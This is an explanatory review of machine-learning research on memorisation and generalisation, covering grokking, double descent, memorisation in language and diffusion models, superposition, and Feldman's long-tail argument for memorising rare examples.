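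**New facts.** Training then continued on 2,000 new facts, together with 8,000 old ones and two-hop questions about the old ones. If a new fact came first in a question, a network with the circuit could usually recover the bridge entity and complete the second hop immediately. If the new fact came second, the network recovered the bridge entity but failed at the second hop until it had another long period of training or many more examples.

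Modular addition cannot reveal this limit, because its table is complete and there are no new numbers to add. With facts, a network can reach near-perfect test accuracy by learning to combine a particular set of facts, without learning a rule that works for any fact it stores. The three-stage account explains how a network generalises from its training examples to the rest of a fixed table, which is narrower than learning to reason in two steps.

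### Language models that see most text once

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. The model usually sees most of this text about once, and different texts become predictable at different times, so there is no single moment when it has fitted its training data. A test of all three stages would have to show that the model had stored particular examples, that a circuit for a related skill grew while the test score stayed flat, and that removing the stored examples raised the score. None of the following studies shows all of this or fully reverse engineers a large language model.

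Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store. They compare the trained model with a reference model that has learned from far more text:

memorised bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

If encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model alone and 50 bits when the trained model is added, the trained model has memorised 150 bits of the passage. A sentence that any good model predicts well adds little to the measured memorisation.

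Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training GPT-style transformers with 100,000 to 20 million weights on random tokens, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. This is well above the 0.785 that Song and Ye estimated for their small transformers, so the figure depends on the network and its training. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Even allowing for compression, such a model could not begin by memorising its whole training set.

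Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, in datasets of increasing size. Test loss rose as the amount of data approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the data exceeded it, and the models memorised less about individual passages. One theory is that a model that cannot store every passage separately has to share information between them. Morris and colleagues describe the point where the data exceeds capacity as the start of grokking, but they are comparing separate models trained on different amounts of data. The result is closer to a critical dataset size than to a sequence of stages within one run.

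A lack of capacity to memorise also cannot explain every case of generalisation, because Nanda and colleagues' transformer had enough capacity to memorise all its training answers and still learned the rule.

### Looking for grokking in a pretraining run

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation within one training run. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an openly published language model with 7 billion weights, and 10,000 pretraining texts from each of four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry. They gave each checkpoint a little extra training in following instructions, then tested it on benchmark questions from the same domains.

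In one test on language models, a text counted as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. The thresholds were set so that 20% to 25% of the texts qualified before the last checkpoint. Benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after many texts had qualified, and this number was higher for mathematics and code than for the other domains.

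Li and colleagues then sorted the texts by when the model memorised them and the questions by when it began to answer them reliably, and matched the groups by similarity of content. In four matched pairs from mathematics, accuracy jumped well after the loss had levelled off, which they call local grokking. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later.

"Memorised" has a weak meaning here, because a model can reach the loss threshold through general knowledge of language. In the chemistry domain, Li and colleagues tried thresholds between 1.5 and 2.0. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right next token, and a loss of 1.5 to about 22%. They also note that the loss can converge before the model has seen some of the data. Even exact reproduction does not prove storage, since Morris and colleagues found that models trained on enough text could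 complete training passages hardly more often than unseen ones.

The grouping may also create part of the delay. If questions are grouped because the model answers them reliably from a certain step, accuracy on them will jump around that step. The researchers also focused on texts memorised early, which leave more time for a later jump. Matching the groups at random would show how much of the delay remains when text and questions are unrelated.

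OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, texts from the same domain began to follow more similar routes through the experts, and the routes changed more smoothly from layer to layer. Routes for mathematics did not become more similar to routes for code.

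Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, with absolute correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, while training loss did not consistently do so. But each correlation is based on a handful of checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will tend to correlate. The results show that the model keeps reorganising when its loss on these texts is nearly flat, which resembles circuit formation. However, the researchers did not identify what the shared routes compute, or remove memorised material to see whether the score changed.

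### A rule that appears and then recedes

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) found a rule that a language model followed early in training and later stopped following. They trained a model with 11.5 million weights on web text for 4,400 steps. After a prefix such as "Sue cried because", the model should give "she" a higher probability than "he". In one run, accuracy on such items had reached 0.94 by step 925 but had fallen close to zero by step 3,500. Accuracy on the matching items with boys' names ended at 1.00.

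Varma and colleagues had produced ungrokking by shrinking the training set, but here the mix of data stayed the same. Li and Sreedhar attribute the loss of the rule to displacement. "He" is more common than "she" in the web text, and the model's growing preference for "he" eventually outweighed the cue from the name. In the two runs where they could measure this reliably, the average preference switched from "she" to "he" within 100 steps of the start of the collapse. The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that contains far more evidence for the rule.

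The strongest causal evidence comes from a different rule, the choice between "a" and "an". The researchers changed "an" to "a" before words beginning with a vowel in TinyStories, at five rates, and left the rest of the text alone. Average accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.67, 0.49, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.00. Restoring a rule was much harder. Adding sentences that supported the pronoun rule to the web text did not produce a valid recovery, even at three times the density found in TinyStories. In one run, the rule held while the extra sentences lasted and then collapsed again.

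The result counts against the broader idea that a generalising solution is stable once a network has found it. It is not simply the three stages in reverse, because a preference for "he" is a crude general pattern rather than a store of training examples, and the web runs used no weight decay that could have removed the rule.

It is less certain how well the model ever learned the pronoun rule on web text. Its accuracy on boys' names was still rising during the collapse, so a temporary preference for "she" after any name could have contributed to the early score. The researchers also found only a weak trace of the name's gender at the point of prediction, even while the model seemed to follow the rule.

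Results from public checkpoints make it less likely that the effect is limited to one tiny model. The pronoun rule appeared early in OLMo-1B and in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. It then collapsed in the Pythia models with fewer than 410 million weights, most severely in the smallest, but not in the larger ones.

### Memorised material that is kept, reused or lost

A network can discard its stored answers to two-hop questions, but it still needs the individual facts. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) examined how a successful network uses these facts. Some of Niu's networks pass their input through the same layers several times, some read from a shared memory, and some do both. All three designs learned to combine held-out facts, while standard transformers stayed near chance.

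In the design with both features, each fact had one main site in the memory. For every fact tested across five runs, the network used the same site whether the fact answered a direct question or formed the second hop of a longer one. Niu then edited single facts. When an edit changed the direct answer, the two-hop answer changed to match in 78% to 92% of cases, depending on the run. The generalising circuit therefore reads stored facts rather than replacing them. Niu did not test whether the networks had also stored two-hop answers and later lost them.

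Pretrained language models can also reuse facts learned by rote. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. The researchers taught each model 100 invented facts per relation, such as "mother of", with a meaningless symbol in place of the relation. They then trained it to answer ordinary questions about some of these facts. Afterwards, the model could also answer questions about the remaining facts, and it could handle new wordings and other languages.

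More repetition in the first phase improved generalisation, even when recall was already perfect. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights recalled all the facts perfectly after either 6 or 20 epochs of rote learning. After the same second phase, its average probability for the right answer to reworded questions was 0.41 with 6 epochs of rote learning and 0.69 with 20.

Wu and colleagues also report a benefit for two-hop questions, but the evidence is weaker. Accuracy was 0.14 without rote learning and after 5, 10 or 15 epochs of it, then rose to 0.36 after 20.

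The models generalised after the researchers changed the training examples, not after longer training on the same ones, so none of this is grokking in the original sense. The results do show that the stored material can make later generalisation possible. Cleanup would be harmful if it removed facts that no rule can supply.

Other memorised material fades without a separate cleanup stage. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, trained a model with 100 million weights on 500 billion tokens of web text without repetition, and compared its loss on seen and unseen text. The advantage for seen text peaked about 0.15 billion tokens after the model had seen it, and had mostly disappeared after 1 to 5 billion. The pattern was the same at checkpoints from 20 billion to 500 billion tokens. So on average, the model stored and lost details of individual texts throughout training,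 though the average could hide some passages it kept.

Repeating the data prevents some of this forgetting. In a second experiment, Zuo and colleagues trained models of the same size on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics, repeated many times and mixed with different amounts of web text. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose and then fell, peaking after about 30 passes through the mathematics data when the mix contained 6% web text, and after about 175 passes when it contained equal amounts of each. The researchers attribute the decline to excessive memorisation.

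In some runs, including the one with 6% web text, accuracy later rose again. Zuo and colleagues suggest a possible link to grokking but leave the second rise unexplained. These models had already generalised to some extent before the decline, so the full curve does not show memorisation followed by generalisation. Tracking the gap in loss between the repeated problems and new ones of the same kind would show whether the models forget memorised detail as accuracy rises again. To test whether this forgetting causes the rise, researchers would also have to locate and remove the memorised material.

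## Networks that generalise before they memorise

Some networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual examples, the reverse of the order in grokking. Researchers described this behaviour in image classifiers in 2017, five years before the first paper on grokking.

### Simple patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs after replacing 20% to 80% of the labels with random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

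Training accuracy gives a rough idea of when memorisation must have begun. If 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels are random, a network that predicts the true class of every image will match about 64% of the training labels, because 60% are unchanged and one in ten of the random ones is correct by chance. To score higher, it has to memorise some of the random labels.

The networks' decisions also became more complicated at this point. Arpit and colleagues counted the images whose predicted class could change if each pixel shifted by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. The share of such images rose sharply as the networks moved from fitting real patterns to fitting random labels.

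Another of their experiments used no label noise. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When the inputs were pure noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. If a network stored examples one by one, they should all be about equally hard to learn, so the result with real data is good evidence that the network was using patterns that many examples share.

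The experiments with random labels are less conclusive about correctly labelled images. A network can classify these correctly either by recognising the class or by storing the label, and measuring accuracy does not reveal which it did. The experiments therefore show that networks learn general patterns before they memorise noise, but not that they store nothing early on.

Networks seem to learn modular addition differently from image classification. At the very start of training, accuracy in Liu and Lu's networks rose slightly sooner on wrong labels than on correct ones. A likely reason for the difference is that photographs contain simple clues useful by themselves. A blue background makes "ship" or "aeroplane" more likely, and learning this reduces the loss on many images at once. In modular addition, knowing only one of the two numbers doesn't narrow down the answer, so there is no similar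 shortcut to the rule.

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that the early experiments did not rigorously explain why networks learn simple patterns first. More is known about deep linear networks trained with squared error. These learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first, and they memorise noise late because it produces only weak correlations. Networks with activation functions may behave similarly, but the theory does not cover them.

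Arpit and colleagues also found that regularisation could slow memorisation without harming generalisation. They compared how well networks fitted random labels with how well they did on real validation images. Dropout worked best, especially combined with training on deliberately altered images. It greatly reduced the fit to random labels, while validation accuracy on real data stayed about the same.

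### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

These results suggest early stopping, which means ending training when validation accuracy peaks, before the network memorises the noise. But in *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that test error sometimes falls again if training continues, which they call epoch-wise double descent.

The main example is a family of image networks of different widths, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. In the smallest networks, test error fell throughout training. In medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the training set, test error fell and then rose. In large networks, it fell, rose until the network had almost fitted the training set, and then fell again. With 10% of labels wrong, the final error could be lower than the first minimum.

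Nakkiran and colleagues explain the peak using effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises this number. They conjecture that more training may increase test error when the number is close to the size of the training set, but reduces it when the number is well above or below. Their intuition is that very few solutions are available to a network that can barely fit the data, so fitting the wrong labels disrupts its other predictions. A network with spare capacity can fit the wrong labels with less disruption.

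The second fall in test error resembles the jump in test accuracy during grokking, but cleanup cannot easily explain it because training error stays close to zero, which means the network still reproduces its wrong labels as test error falls. This is closer to what Doshi and colleagues found in modular addition, where a network generalised while retaining the wrong labels it had memorised.

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) replicated epoch-wise double descent on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, but only in networks wide enough to fit the data. In those networks, the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the image rose and fell along with test error. One interpretation is that the network continues to fit each wrong label but confines its effect to a smaller region around the mislabelled image.

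Double descent over training time does not always occur. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, found it only when label noise exceeded a critical level, both in a mathematical model and in experiments. Chou and colleagues traced one example to a worsening encoder and a readout that no longer suited it, and attributed both to a non-standard training procedure.

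### Grokking and double descent in one scheme

*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) proposes that the two effects come from the same process. In their model, a network learns three kinds of pattern. Heuristics are fast to learn and generalise well, but may cover only some examples. Overfitting patterns are slightly slower to learn and generalise poorly. The third kind is slow to learn but generalises well, and training eventually favours it.

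Each pattern i classifies a training example correctly with a probability that follows an S-shaped curve over time:

pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

Here γ is the largest share of examples the pattern can cover, α is its learning speed, and b is the time when it reaches half of γ. Each pattern also has a score for how well it generalises. If several patterns fit the same example, the model averages their scores, unless one is the favoured pattern, in which case the model uses only that pattern's score.

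An example with invented numbers shows how this produces both curves. Suppose a heuristic covers 60% of examples and generalises perfectly, so test accuracy starts at 60%. An overfitting pattern then covers every training example but never generalises. Training accuracy rises to 100%, and test accuracy falls to 30%, because the two patterns now share the examples that the heuristic covers. Finally, the slow pattern covers 90% of examples, generalises perfectly and takes precedence. Test accuracy rises to 93%, which completes the double descent.

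If the heuristic covers only 2% of examples and the slow pattern covers all of them, test accuracy goes from 2% to 1% to 100%, which is grokking. On this view, a network that groks learns something general before it memorises, but this covers too few examples to have a noticeable effect on test accuracy.

Davies and colleagues found such a heuristic in division modulo 97. Early in training, the network learns that 0 divided by anything is 0, which covers one in 97 entries in the table and produces a small bump in test accuracy. As the network memorises, accuracy on the rest of the test set falls below chance. The same bump appears in Power and colleagues' original results, although they did not comment on it.

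Experiments on double descent support the idea that relative learning speed matters. Davies and colleagues report that Heckel and Yilmaz removed double descent by adjusting the learning rates of different layers so that they learned at the same pace, and that Stephenson and Lee could avoid it by removing the slow features or speeding them up. These experiments are stronger tests than fitting curves because they change the proposed cause.

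The model itself explains less, because it assumes the speeds and the final preference and can reproduce many different curves by adjusting four quantities for each pattern. It must also account for why weight decay speeds up generalisation in grokking but can prevent networks from learning slow features in studies of double descent. Davies and colleagues speculate that weight decay hinders memorisation in grokking, but did not test this.

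Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, base their scheme on cost as well as speed. They start from the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues and ask how it changes with the size of the network. In one-layer transformers for addition modulo 113, a network with a hidden size of 64 needed about 3,000 training examples to generalise almost perfectly, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed about 4,000. Larger networks could also memorise more random labels. Combining the two trends gives four outcomes:

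| Training set | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Too large for the network to memorise | Progression: the network memorises part of the data, then learns some of the rule, which also raises training accuracy |
| Small enough to memorise, and below the critical size | Memorisation only |
| Close to the critical size | Partial generalisation |
| Above the critical size but still small enough to memorise | Grokking |

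Huang and colleagues use this scheme to explain double descent over network size, not over training time. With 2,600 training examples, very small networks generalised a little because they could not memorise everything. Networks with hidden sizes between 24 and 40 memorised the whole training set and had zero validation accuracy, and larger ones began to generalise again. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, this dip in accuracy disappeared. The scheme also predicted that a harder task would deepen the dip. With (a + b)² modulo 113 as the task and 3,000 examples, validation accuracy fell to zero at a hidden size of 24, which had not happened with ordinary addition.

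The successful prediction is good evidence for the scheme on this kind of task, but the measured critical sizes are less reliable. They come from accuracy at the end of training, and Varma and colleagues showed that a network can take millions of epochs to generalise when data is scarce. Some of the smaller networks might have needed more time to generalise. Huang and colleagues also inferred the circuits from validation accuracy instead of measuring them inside the network.

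In progression, too, the network memorises some examples before it generalises. It cannot store all the answers, so it can lower the training loss by learning the rule. In grokking, the stored answers already fit the data before the rule replaces them. The parameter norm rose as the networks generalised in progression, but fell in grokking.

The researchers then mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples that had random answers. The network had to be about 1,570 times as large to generalise on addition. Giving the two tasks separate weights reduced the size required, which suggests that the tasks had been competing for the same capacity. Material that a network cannot discard may therefore delay or prevent generalisation on a different task.

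### Image generators that copy late

In modular addition, a network can fit the training data equally well by learning the rule or by storing every answer. Diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, fit their training data best by memorising it. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images, and it creates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. On a finite training set, the model with the lowest possible training loss always turns the noise into a copy of one of the training images.

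Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied when diffusion models begin to copy their training images. They trained networks on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces; the main network had 4 million weights. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and compared them with test images and training images. They counted a generated image as copied if its distance to the closest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second closest.

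Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began much later, and the time was proportional to the number of training images:

start of copying ≈ 300 × number of images

The network started copying its training images after about 300,000 steps with 1,000 images and 3 million with 10,000. Between the time its image quality stopped improving and the time copying started, it produced good new images. By these figures, the gap would close at around 330 images, and with fewer, copying would start while quality was still improving.

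Larger training sets delay memorisation even when networks see each image equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using the whole training set at every step, so that after any given number of steps every network had seen each of its images the same number of times. They needed this test because, with the usual batches of 512 images, a network starts to copy after seeing each training image about 154,000 times, however many images there are, so repetition alone could have explained the formula.

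Doubling the network's width roughly halved both the time it took to produce good images and the time it took to begin copying its training data, so the ratio between the two stayed the same. If the training set is too large for the network to memorise, copying should never begin.

A simplified model shows where the two times come from. Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer, trained on data from a bell-shaped distribution. Its training splits into independent components, each of which shrinks its remaining error as

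error(t) = error(0) × exp(−cλt)

where c is a constant and λ measures how strongly the data drives that component. A component with a λ a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as long to learn. The calculation gives two separate groups. Components with large λ capture the overall distribution, and their speed does not depend on the number of examples. Components with small λ capture details of the particular training set, and when the network is much larger than the dataset, the time to learn them grows in proportion to the number of examples.

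Generalisation comes before memorisation in both the face experiments and the calculation, so this order is unlikely to be an accident of one network. The tests cover networks of 1 million to 16 million weights, trained with a simpler optimiser than most diffusion models use. With Adam, a more common optimiser, the generalisation and memorisation times also appeared on artificial data, after far fewer steps.

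Once these networks start copying their training data, they do not later recover. The training loss favours memorisation, so further training leads towards it unless the network lacks the capacity. Early stopping therefore helps, whereas in grokking it would leave the network with only its memorised answers.

### Storing examples or storing features

The studies above infer memorisation from what a network outputs. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, used a network so small that they could draw what it stored. Its input has 10,000 numbers, called features, each of which is zero 99.9% of the time. The network compresses them into only two numbers, h, and then tries to reconstruct the input:

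h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network represented each training example as two numbers, which can be drawn as a point on a plane. With a small training set, these points formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example, while the directions of the individual features looked disordered. With a large training set, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. It now stored features, which also occur in new data, instead of individual examples.

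Both arrangements are cases of superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has dimensions. The drawings were messy between the two regimes, and average test loss was higher there than on either side. This is double descent as the amount of data increases, and it occurred without label noise. The researchers attribute it to the compression, which makes some error unavoidable.

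Two outside researchers repeated the experiment, and their results appear alongside the paper. Marius Hobbhahn found the same effect with a tenth as many features. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but his network started storing features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and nobody found out why.

Jermyn also tested what determines the point at which the network begins to store features. Changing the strength of weight decay did not move this point, but changing how often each feature appeared did. The network began to store features once each had appeared about ten times in the training set. The pattern was less exact in networks with more hidden dimensions.

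Jermyn's result for weight decay does not rule out a competition over parameter norm, because Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size should not depend on the strength of the decay either. The result is evidence against the simpler idea that stronger decay makes storing examples impossible sooner.

These experiments mostly compare networks trained on different amounts of data, so they do not by themselves show the order in which a network learns features and memorises examples. But with intermediate amounts of data, some networks briefly learned features and had lost them by the end of training. Other networks, trained on data in which one example was repeated, came close to memorising that example and then dropped it. The same tiny model can therefore move towards or away from memorisation during training, depending on the data.

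A network can also store memorised examples and general features at the same time. In one run with 30,000 examples, one example appeared five times. The network stored it alongside four features, and the fifth feature disappeared. The network had so little room that memorising the example reduced what it could generalise.

### Rare examples worth memorising

In the cases so far, memorisation has either not helped or has harmed performance on new data. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that it can be necessary for the best possible test accuracy when the data has a long tail, meaning many rare kinds of example that together make up a substantial share of the total.

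Suppose a training set contains 10,000 photographs of animals, and only one shows a kiwi. It is labelled "bird", but the kiwi has no visible wings and looks unlike the other birds in the set, so a network can classify it correctly only by storing its label. If kiwis make up one in 10,000 of all photographs, and the network treats one kiwi like another, the stored label will also help with about one new photograph in 10,000. If kiwis are a thousand times rarer, it will almost never help.

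A learner cannot tell from a single photograph whether it is useful or worthless to memorise. Ignoring all such examples would lose the useful ones, so the best strategy is to memorise them all. Feldman proved a version of this in which each example that appears once and that the network fails to fit adds at least a fixed amount to its expected error. In a typical long-tailed distribution with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten classes, the best achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

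The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. The learner should store the label of an example that is the only one of its kind, because it has no better evidence. If the training set contains many similar examples, the learner can infer the right label from them, so storing the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm.

Feldman defines memorisation differently from the studies of grokking:

memorisation of an example = chance of getting it right after training with it − chance of getting it right after training without it

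By Feldman's definition, a network can memorise one example of a kiwi and recognise new kiwis because of it. In the grokking literature, memorisation instead means storing answers that do not help with unseen examples. A network that has learned modular addition would score close to zero on Feldman's measure, even if traces of its memorising circuit remained, because it would still get a sum right if that sum had been missing from its training set.

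Part of Feldman's evidence comes from training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single example. In one comparison, such a method lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers. This fits the theory, but privacy methods also add random noise during training, which could account for some of the drop in accuracy.

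Later studies have tested Feldman's theory more directly. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to do so on language tasks. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), experiments on images and language support it, but it remains unclear how far theories of this kind apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of them.

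For long-tailed data, then, cleanup that removed every stored example would lower test accuracy.

### What decides the order

A network first learns whichever solution it can learn faster, but the training objective and the network's capacity influence which one remains. In modular addition with weight decay, memorisation is usually faster, but the rule has the lower total loss. Diffusion models learn the general pattern faster, although copying the training examples gives a lower loss. With noisy image labels, the network must store the exceptions to reach the lowest training loss, whether or not it also learns the general pattern.

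| Condition | What experiments have tested | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Relative speed | Network size determines whether generalisation on modular division is delayed. Aligning the learning speeds of layers removes double descent. | One mechanism explains both grokking and double descent. |
| Amount of data | More data shortens the delay in arithmetic and postpones copying in image generators. | The same principle sets both times. |
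| Noise | With random labels, image networks learn real patterns before fitting the noise. Enough label noise can produce double descent over training time. | Modular addition differs because it has no simple clues that are useful by themselves. |
| Regularisation | Dropout slows the memorisation of random labels. Stronger weight decay often brings generalisation forward in arithmetic. | Weight decay does this by hindering memorisation. |
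| Rare cases | Experiments on images and language support the claim that memorising rare examples improves test accuracy. | Networks learn common patterns first and store rare examples last. |

Networks may plausibly memorise rare examples last, because few other examples push the weights in the same direction. But Feldman's theory concerns only the finished network, so it does not predict when memorisation happens. If rare examples do come last, the final part of training on real data may combine useful and harmful memorisation, and a single test score would show only their net effect.
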